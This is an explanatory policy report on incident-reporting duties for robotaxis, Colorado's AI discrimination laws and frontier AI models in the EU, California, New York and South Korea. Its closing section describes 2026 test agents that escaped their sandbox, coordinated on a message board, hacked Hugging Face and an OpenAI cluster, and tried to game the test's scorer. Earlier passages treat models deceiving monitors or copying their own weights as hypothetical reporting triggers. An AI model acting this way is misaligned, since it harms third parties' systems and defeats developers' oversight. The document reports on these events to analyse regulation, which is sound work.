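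The June remedy evidently did not solve the whole problem. California barred Waymo from its motorways on 11 November after more cars entered a closure, though Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The two November recalls came days later (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars, and one recall still had no remedy at the end of the month, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

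Robotaxis can also do harm without crashing, for example by blocking a fire engine. In July 2026 NHTSA's head told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). If companies had to report selected near misses, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed road, the agency would learn of these cases without being overwhelmed by reports of hard braking.

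### Waymo's safety figures and other research

Waymo publishes its mileage, so its crash rate can be calculated. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Waymo chose the human comparison itself, and such comparisons are difficult because people do not report all their minor crashes to the police.

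A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims instead of reported crashes. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two claims for bodily injury, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers, and nine for property damage, compared with 78. The study is good supporting evidence because injured people and their lawyers file claims whether or not a company reports the crash. But Waymo employees helped write it, and two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate.

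In an independent 2024 study, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven cars. The automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash in most situations, but about five times the odds at dawn or dusk and twice the odds when turning. The study combined several companies and both kinds of system and had no mileage data, so it is better evidence of the conditions in which automation performs poorly than of how safe Waymo is.

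The evidence on deaths is still limited. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The figure follows from the 3/n rule for rare failures and a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo has only just driven that far, mostly on city streets, so its record on injuries is much stronger evidence than its record on deaths.

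The federal government is working on rules for how automated cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The White House budget office (OMB) lists a separate planned rule that would identify metrics for tracking safety outcomes. NHTSA could start by requiring every company on its list to report its miles by road type and explain how it detects crashes.

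## Colorado's duty to report discrimination by AI systems

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to report discrimination by their AI systems, rather than crashes or injuries. An employer that discovered its hiring software had discriminated would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general. FPF (2024), a think tank on privacy law, listed the developer's version of this duty under "incident reporting". No company had to file a report, because the legislature delayed the Act and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

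### Which systems and which harms the Act covered

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), an AI system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. Consequential decisions were those with a significant effect on somebody's access to, or the cost of, education, work, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A system was a substantial factor if its output assisted the decision and could change the result. A hiring tool that ranked applicants would have been high-risk even if recruiters read every CV, because a low ranking could still keep somebody from getting an interview.

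The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as any use of an AI system that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. FPF reads this as covering both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, where a rule applies to everyone but hurts one group more. The update that marked down CVs with career gaps could therefore have counted, although nobody meant to harm mothers.

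Colorado's duty could apply to harm to a single person, whereas the European Commission's draft guidance would require reports only of large-scale breaches of fundamental rights. But the word "unlawful" narrowed Colorado's definition of discrimination. American employment law, similarly to EU law, has a defence for tests that the job requires, so an employer that found a gap in its pass rates could argue that it had not yet found discrimination.

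### What companies had to report within 90 days

| Who reports | What triggers the report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own testing shows that a system in use has caused discrimination, or is reasonably likely to have done so | Attorney general, and all known deployers and other developers of the system |
| Developer | A deployer sends it a credible report that the system has caused discrimination | The same |
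| Deployer | It discovers that the system has caused discrimination | Attorney general |

Each report was due "without unreasonable delay" and within 90 days, six times the EU's general limit of 15 days. The developer had to disclose the known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination from the system's intended uses, but may not have had to describe what had happened to anyone.

Deployers had a narrower duty to report than developers. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024) would have required deployers to report discrimination that their system was "reasonably likely" to have caused, but the final text covered only discrimination that the system "has caused". An employer whose figures for 40 applicants suggested discrimination could have waited for proof, which a small employer may never get.

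The Act also did not require a deployer to tell the developer, or require the attorney general to warn anyone else. Suppose an employer tells both the attorney general and the tool company on day 90. The tool company then has until day 180 to warn its other customers, unless a court considers that an unreasonable delay. If 200 employers use the tool and each receives 1,200 applications a year, it will rank about 118,000 applications in those 180 days.

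Small deployers had to report discrimination too, but the Act treated certain banks and insurers as compliant if they were already subject to other rules on AI. ZwillGen, a law firm, therefore overstates the duty when it writes that all deployers had to report "without exception".

### Yearly assessments and the legal defence

Deployers also had to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of a substantial modification. Each assessment had to cover the system's purpose and data, any foreseeable risks of discrimination, the steps taken against them and how the deployer monitored the system in use. The deployer had to keep these assessments for at least three years after it stopped using the system. It had to submit them only if the attorney general demanded them.

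A modification was substantial only if it created a new and "reasonably foreseeable" risk of discrimination, so an update with an unexpected effect might not have required an assessment until the next yearly one.

A separate provision required deployers to review each system every year "to ensure" that it was not causing discrimination. This was the Act's most important monitoring duty because it concerned what the system did in practice.

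The Act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A court would presume that they had done so if they met the Act's other requirements, including the duty to report, but the attorney general could try to prove otherwise.

A company that had broken the Act had a further defence if it discovered and corrected the violation through internal review, adversarial testing or feedback it had encouraged. It also had to comply with both the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It could instead follow an equivalent recognised risk framework. The company had to prove that it met these conditions.

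### Why a company might prefer not to look

A duty to report discrimination only after discovering it can put careful companies at a disadvantage. Suppose two employers use the same biased hiring tool and unfairly reject the same number of women. The one that compares men's and women's results every month finds the bias and has to report it, while the one that never compares them has nothing to report.

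Suppose an employer thinks there is a 20% chance that its tool discriminates, and a proper check costs $20,000. If the check finds discrimination, reporting it and settling with applicants will cost $300,000. If the employer doesn't check, there is a 10% chance that somebody else will expose any discrimination, which will by then cost $1 million. The expected costs are:

checking = $20,000 + 0.2 × $300,000 = $80,000

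not checking = 0.2 × 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $20,000

An employer that cares only about money would check only if the chance of exposure were above 40%. Lowering the cost of reporting and settling to $100,000 would reduce this threshold to 20%, still twice the assumed chance.

Reporting under the 2024 Act carried legal risk. A company that reported "algorithmic discrimination" would have come close to admitting that it had broken the law, because the Act defined the term to cover only unlawful treatment. Applicants could not sue under the Act, but they kept their rights under existing discrimination law, and a company that corrected its own mistakes could use that as a defence only against the attorney general. The Act exempted impact assessments from Colorado's open records law but not the 90-day notices, so an applicant's lawyer might have been able to obtain a notice unless another exemption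 applied.

The Act's duties did not apply where compliance would violate an evidentiary privilege, so a company could also have tried to avoid a report by having its lawyers commission the bias test and then claiming that the results were privileged. A court might have rejected this claim, because privilege generally protects communications with a lawyer rather than the underlying facts.

### Whether the required assessments solved the problem

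The yearly review partly solved this problem for larger deployers, because a company that never checked for discrimination would have broken the Act even if it had found none. The attorney general could also have requested the company's assessments, which made exposure more likely.

But the Act did not specify how deployers should check for discrimination. It did not require them to compare pass rates, test the software with matched CVs or collect data on applicants' race or disability, which many employers do not have. The impact assessment had to include only what was "reasonably known by or available to the deployer". It also had to list "any metrics" the deployer used, so a deployer that measured nothing could have left that part blank. An employer could have read the supplier's brochure, asked its recruiters whether they had noticed anything and recorded that it had found no discrimination.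 The attorney general could have argued that this did not "ensure" that the system was not discriminating, but no court ruled on the question.

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from the assessments and the yearly review if they used the system as its developer intended, did not train it on their own data and passed on any suitable assessment from the developer. They still had to report any discrimination they discovered. The exemption is understandable, since small employers can seldom detect a pattern alone, but it made the developer's own checks more important.

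The Act did not expressly require developers to test their systems after sale, although the duty of reasonable care might have required some testing. The Act referred to a developer's "ongoing testing and analysis" only as a way of discovering discrimination. Developers had the least specific duty to look for patterns of discrimination, even though they were best placed to find them.

The assessments therefore only partly solved the problem. A better rule would have specified what large deployers had to count and how often, required developers to pool the results, and required both to report any discrimination they knew or should have known about.

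### From the governor's reservations to repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act on 17 May 2024 but asked legislators to "significantly improve" it, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. In his signing letter, he objected that the Act regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. Law Week Colorado's *New draft poised to replace Colorado AI Act* reports that he later warned the Act was too complex and could stifle innovation.

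A reporting duty limited to intentional discrimination would miss most of the cases that monitoring could find, because biased software has no intent and the company using it may not know about the bias. The objection that the law covers unintentional discrimination is therefore weak for a reporting duty.

The software industry wanted to remove part of the reporting duty from the start. In December 2024 the trade group BSA sent legislators a marked-up copy of the Act, BSA's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which deleted the developer's duty to report to the attorney general and to customers. The markup would also have made deployers responsible only for risks they introduced and information they held. A bill that failed in 2025 would have removed both the developer's and the deployer's duty to notify the attorney general.

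Legislators instead postponed the Act from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the Act in federal court. The court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). After two years of attempts to amend the Act, the legislature passed the replacement on 9 May (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026), and Polis signed it five days later. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the original was "pretty aggressive".

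Law Week Colorado reports that industry groups mostly welcomed the new approach as clearer and less burdensome, while consumer advocates had reservations. EPIC, a privacy and civil-liberties group, says in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new law repeals significant portions of the old one.

Industry's complaint about the burden applies more strongly to the assessments than to the reports, since a notice to the attorney general takes little time to write. But keeping the reports without the assessments would have worsened the discovery problem, because only companies that chose to test their systems would have had anything to report.

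### What the 2026 law requires instead

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that "materially influence" decisions in most of the areas previously covered, but no longer includes legal services.

| Subject | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers, within 90 days | None |
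| Developer's warnings to deployers | Risks of discrimination, within 90 days of discovering it | Known risks, and notice of important changes "within a reasonable time" |
| Impact assessment and review for discrimination | Yearly | None |
| Explanation to a person after an adverse decision | Yes, with no fixed deadline | Within 30 days |
| Human review after an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
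| Time to correct a violation before legal action | None guaranteed | 60 days, if correction is possible and the violation was not knowing or repeated |

Some of the developer's duty to warn survives, but none of the warnings go to the attorney general. If the tool company learned that its software scored mothers lower, it would probably have to tell employers, because it must disclose known risks and any change in the system's limitations. It must also announce an update if it "knows or reasonably should know" that the update is likely to materially affect the system's performance. That wording is better than the old discovery trigger because a company cannot escape the duty just by not looking.

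The new law relies more on the people the decisions affect. A rejected applicant can ask which tool and version the employer used and what kinds of personal data the tool processed. If enough applicants shared the answers they received, a lawyer might connect a group of rejections to one update. But the employer has no duty under this law to calculate how many women the tool rejected.

Developers and deployers can both be liable under state discrimination law, with fault divided between them. A contract generally cannot make one pay for the other's share. This gives both a financial reason to prevent discrimination, but only if somebody can prove that it happened. Employers must keep records for three years after each decision, but only those needed to show compliance with the new law, and these might not include results by sex or race.

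The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027 and published a draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules are published. He argued that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" gives businesses no firm basis for planning. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. The final rules are unlikely to restore the duty to report discrimination, whichever side's requests are accepted, because they can only implement and clarify a law that does not contain it.

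Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law, but Zweifel-Keegan reported in *A view from DC* (2026) that the January start date still stood on 20 November. From January 2028 the attorney general must tell legislators each year how many enforcement actions the office has brought and how many companies it gave time to correct a violation. Those figures will mostly concern missing notices, explanations and records, so legislators will still not know how often AI systems discriminate in Colorado.

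## Incident reporting for the most capable models in the EU, California and New York

The EU, California and New York have incident reporting duties for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models. These duties are separate from the rules for cars, medical devices and hiring tools because those rules apply to a known use, while the same general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and rank job applicants. The EU's duty has applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. New York's starts on 1 January 2027.

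### Why general-purpose models need their own rules

The developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know what its customers do with it. In the hiring example, the tool company would report discrimination under the EU's high-risk rules, but fifty other companies might have built products on the same faulty version of the model. Only the model's developer can correct the fault for all of them at once.

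A frontier model can also do damage before its release, while its developer is training it, testing it or using it internally. Its most valuable part is its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model behaves. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards, even if the developer had never sold access to it.

All three laws identify the most capable models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore normally fall only under the EU's reporting duty.

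Computing power is a rough measure of ability, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge. For example, a company can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. The guidelines don't require the company to count the computing power used for the large model, so a very capable small model could stay below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk.

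### The EU's borrowed definition

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities, "without undue delay". A provider that never looks for incidents breaches the duty to keep track of them, whereas under Colorado's 2024 Act a developer that never looked might have had nothing to report.

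The Act's definition of a serious incident does not fit this duty well. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as covering an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to one of four kinds of harm, from death to serious damage to property. But a model is only one component of an AI system, which also needs other parts, such as a chat window. Read literally, the definition would require no report from a model's provider until somebody had built a system with the model and that system had done harm.

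The Commission's guidelines extend the definition to any incident or malfunction of a general-purpose model that directly or indirectly leads to one of the four harms. This is a modest change, and Article 55(1)(c) would achieve little without it.

The guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks, theft of the model's parameters, and cases where the model copies its own parameters out of secure storage. These events count even if they harm no one. The Commission includes them because a breach may affect the provider's other duties under Article 55, which are to reduce systemic risks and protect the model.

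The policy is sensible, because a regulator should know about stolen weights before somebody uses them, but the legal basis is weaker. Article 55 covers cybersecurity in a separate point that requires protection but not reports, and copying the weights does not by itself cause any of the four harms. The guidelines are not binding, so if the Commission fined a provider for not reporting a theft, the provider would have a reasonable case before the EU's Court of Justice.

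It is also unclear whether the duty covers a model that never reaches the market. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with its main training run, so an incident during testing can count if the provider later releases the model. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that kept its strongest model for its own researchers could argue that it had nothing to report under Article 55.

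Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats later versions as the same model if the provider builds them on the same main training run, so a company that kept improving an old model could benefit from the later date. For newer models, the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

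### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The AI Act sets no number of days for these reports, and the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems does not deal with them. The deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
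| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |

Each period starts on the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. This starting point is clearer than the one in Article 73 for high-risk systems. But the Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

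The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, and its recommendations to the authorities. The recommendations could be the most useful part in an emergency. If a model had found a flaw in widely used banking software, for example, the company could recommend that the authorities warn banks before its own investigation was finished.

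Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolution, it must send a final report that adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. A near miss alone does not trigger a report.

Suppose a company discovers on 1 March 2027 that somebody has copied its model's weights. It must report this within five days, by 6 March. If it reports on 6 March, updates are due by 3 April and 1 May. If it resolves the incident on 10 May, the final report is due by 9 July, more than four months after the discovery.

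The company largely decides when an incident is resolved. The Code requires it first to take corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. Nobody can recover stolen model weights once copies are circulating, so a company might declare a theft resolved after improving its security, even though the thieves still have the model.

The Code also includes requirements to help developers learn how people use their models. Signatories must review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell customers and others how to report incidents to them or to the authorities. In the hiring example, the tool company could then tell the model company that mothers' scores had fallen. If the model had led to a breach of the applicants' rights, the model company would have 15 days to report it.

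The fundamental rights category may be too wide. For high-risk systems, the Commission's draft guidance would limit reports to large-scale breaches, but that limit does not apply to general-purpose models. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could easily state something false about a private person every day, and each statement might breach data protection law. The Code lets a company combine similar incidents from the same reporting period, which would reduce paperwork but not settle which breaches matter.

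A company that does not sign the Code has to show by other means that it complies with Article 55. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with the Code's, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. The Code's deadlines will therefore probably influence what counts as "undue delay" for non-signatories too.

### The Commission's template

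The European Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The form's fields follow the Code. Companies send reports through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

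act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, an article from a European group of law firms, notes two features of the template. The Commission makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should encourage companies to report early, although it does not stop the Commission from investigating the facts they disclose. The template also lacks a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. That is a small omission, but an official who opens the third document on an incident should be able to see at once whether to expect a fourth.

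### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is better known as SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which is any of these events:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
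- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

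Reports of the first kind of incident come too late to give much warning. If thieves copied a model's weights in March and used them in September to shut down a hospital's computers, the developer would have nothing to report until a patient was harmed. By then it might be unable to tell that the attackers had used its model. A duty to report the theft itself, as in the EU's Code, would give the authorities six months to prepare.

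SB 53's whistleblower section uses a broader definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects but does not widen the duty to report. The difference matters for cases such as the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where the recorded harm was economic and reputational.

"Loss of control" is not defined. If an AI agent ignored an instruction to stop and a warehouse robot it was operating broke a worker's finger, the developer might have to report it, because "bodily injury" has no minimum severity. But if a chatbot recommended a fatal dose of a drug and the user took it and died, that would probably not count as loss of control, because the chatbot was answering a question as its developer intended. The death would not meet the catastrophic threshold either.

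The fourth kind of incident is the most unusual because it requires only a warning sign, not injury or damage. An example is a model that falsifies its activity log to hide that it has given itself access to more computers. SB 53 excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which is reasonable because researchers who try to provoke deception would otherwise generate many reports. The exclusion would not cover a model that unexpectedly deceived its developer during a test of its programming skills. But the developer decides whether the behaviour shows a material increase in catastrophic risk, and the law gives no criteria for deciding this.

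### What California receives, and when

In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was connected with internal use of a model. The developer does not have to explain the cause or what it has done to prevent a repeat. It may amend the report if it learns more, but it does not have to. This brevity is useful in a first warning but a serious weakness for learning from incidents, because the state may never receive any further information.

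Members of the public can also report incidents through the same portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes as confidential. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates, must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The state could learn from these summaries about a powerful model that the public cannot use. SB 53 does not directly require a new assessment each quarter, so a summary may have little in it. However, the developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages these risks, and it breaks the law if it does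 not follow it.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or that it has violated the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. Employees who don't manage these risks would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

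### Confidentiality and fines in California

California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law because, according to the legislature, publishing them might endanger the public or make it harder to deal with an incident. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

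The public will have to rely on a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so the number of incidents reported in 2026 is not yet public. Few companies train models above the threshold, so readers might easily guess which one a detailed description referred to. The office may therefore leave out most of the details that other developers could learn from.

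The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers above the $500 million revenue threshold. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold little would have the same duty to report incidents, but would face no fine under SB 53 for ignoring it. Even for a large company, the fine is small compared with the EU's, where a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face up to €600 million for failing to report.

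### New York's 72-hour limit

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds as SB 53 and largely the same four kinds of incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

New York differs mainly in its reporting deadline. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it has, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. New York also has the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, but a developer that tells the police must still report to the state within 72 hours.

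Suppose engineers find strong evidence at 6 p.m. on a Friday that a model has been falsifying its logs, and they spend two weeks confirming it. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only after those two weeks, and report 15 days later. In New York, it would probably have to report by 6 p.m. on Monday. The New York rule is better because a company cannot extend its deadline by investigating slowly, although the deadline still depends on what the company has learned, not on what it should have noticed.

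New York's incident report has the same four parts as California's, and amendments are also optional. But New York's new oversight office can write rules that require more, including information after an incident. It could, for example, require an explanation of the cause within 60 days.

### Registration and secrecy in New York

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of New York's Department of Financial Services. It opened an online portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

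Each company must file a statement giving its names and addresses and, if it is privately held, identifying everyone who owns 5% or more of it. It must renew the statement every two years and whenever its ownership changes. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file the statement or correct false information. Registration gives New York a list of the companies it should expect reports from, while SB 53 does not provide California with such a list.

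New York's RAISE Act requires both large and smaller frontier developers to report incidents. Registration and the main fines, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, although Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) describes the Act as a whole as covering companies of that size. The Act exempts accredited universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models.

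New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the exemption still applies if the office sends a report to another government body. The office's first yearly summary is not due until January 2028. The Act gives victims no right to sue over violations, so enforcement depends on the state.

New York is still hiring the people who will do this work. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported on the office's first full-time appointment in September. The attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). A 72-hour deadline is useful only if somebody reads the reports quickly. The federal road-safety agency dropped its one-day deadline for crash reports partly because it often did not follow up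 on them for several days.

Both states may accept reports made under equivalent federal rules if their offices designate those rules. New York would still require a copy of every report, but California's law does not, so California's office could stop receiving reports from companies that chose to report under the federal rules.

Reports can also be scattered among the states. Chip Dispatch lists a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, that takes effect in 2027. Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help because each report may describe only the part of an incident that its state's law covers.

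### The same event under each law

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Largely the same as California |
| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Recipient | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for imminent danger | DIGIT; police or another suitable authority for imminent danger |
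| Follow-up | Every four weeks, and a final report | Optional | Optional, unless DIGIT requires it |
| Publicity | Confidential | Confidential, with a yearly summary from 2027 | Confidential, with a yearly summary from 2028 |

The triggers differ more than the deadlines. The next table applies them to four invented events in 2027, assuming the developer has signed the EU's Code and sells its model in all three places.

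| Event | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights, and nobody is hurt | 5 days | No report | No report |
| A chatbot recommends a fatal dose to one user | 10 days | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| A model in internal use hides its actions from its developer's monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Probably no report | 15 days, if catastrophic risk has materially increased | 72 hours, on the same condition |
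| A model gives expert help with a chemical weapon that seriously injures 60 people | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |

If the chemical attack killed anyone, the EU deadline would fall to 10 days. California and New York would require a warning within 24 hours if more attacks seemed imminent.

The theft and the single death would be reportable in the EU, and the deception in California and New York. The deception would also be reportable in the EU if the model had caused a serious cybersecurity breach, for example by copying its own weights to an outside server. A developer that wanted one internal procedure for all three places should therefore combine the triggers, use the shortest deadline and write the longer EU report. This would add little work compared with deciding during an emergency which law applied.

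### South Korea's duty to monitor

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Eichen, a lawyer at ZwillGen, and has separate safety requirements for frontier models. Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, according to the think tank ECIPE. The law firm Cooley (2026) says the duty applies to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and that companies may have to report the results of their safety measures to the science ministry. The US International Trade Administration lists further criteria, including use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

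The monitoring duty in South Korea's AI Basic Act is comparable to the EU's, but the Act leaves deadlines to more detailed rules. A draft notice described by the law firm Baker Botts would require a report within seven days of a serious incident and within one month of a material change or a new risk, as well as yearly reports. If the final notice keeps the one-month rule, the government would learn of some dangerous changes before they caused an incident. In China, a project leader has to report such changes only to the ethics committee.

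## The 2026 escapes from testing and what had to be reported

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, while California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold in their state's law. Experts disagree about whether the EU's reporting duty covered it.

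### What the models did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had left some safeguards off so the results would show the models' full ability. The models ran as agents, which carry out many steps without human direction. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some tasks may have had no solution.

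Agents that were stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They improvised a message board, shared what they found, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for information about the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, roughly 700 of whom joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the researchers work at METR and one at Redwood Research, both independent AI research organisations.

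In their reasoning, agents often described the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. A few refused. The main purpose of the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could make their cheating look legitimate. They had misunderstood the scorer, and the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also copied some private data into a public dataset. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had rebuilt the compromised machines and found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. The agents also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and misused an account at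 another service. On 19 July they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

### Eight weeks of warning signs

OpenAI's two accounts and Hugging Face's notice give the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents going online without permission. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a message board. They let the test continue. |
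| 5 July | Staff find that someone has taken administrator control of an internal server, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected. |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents. |
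| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

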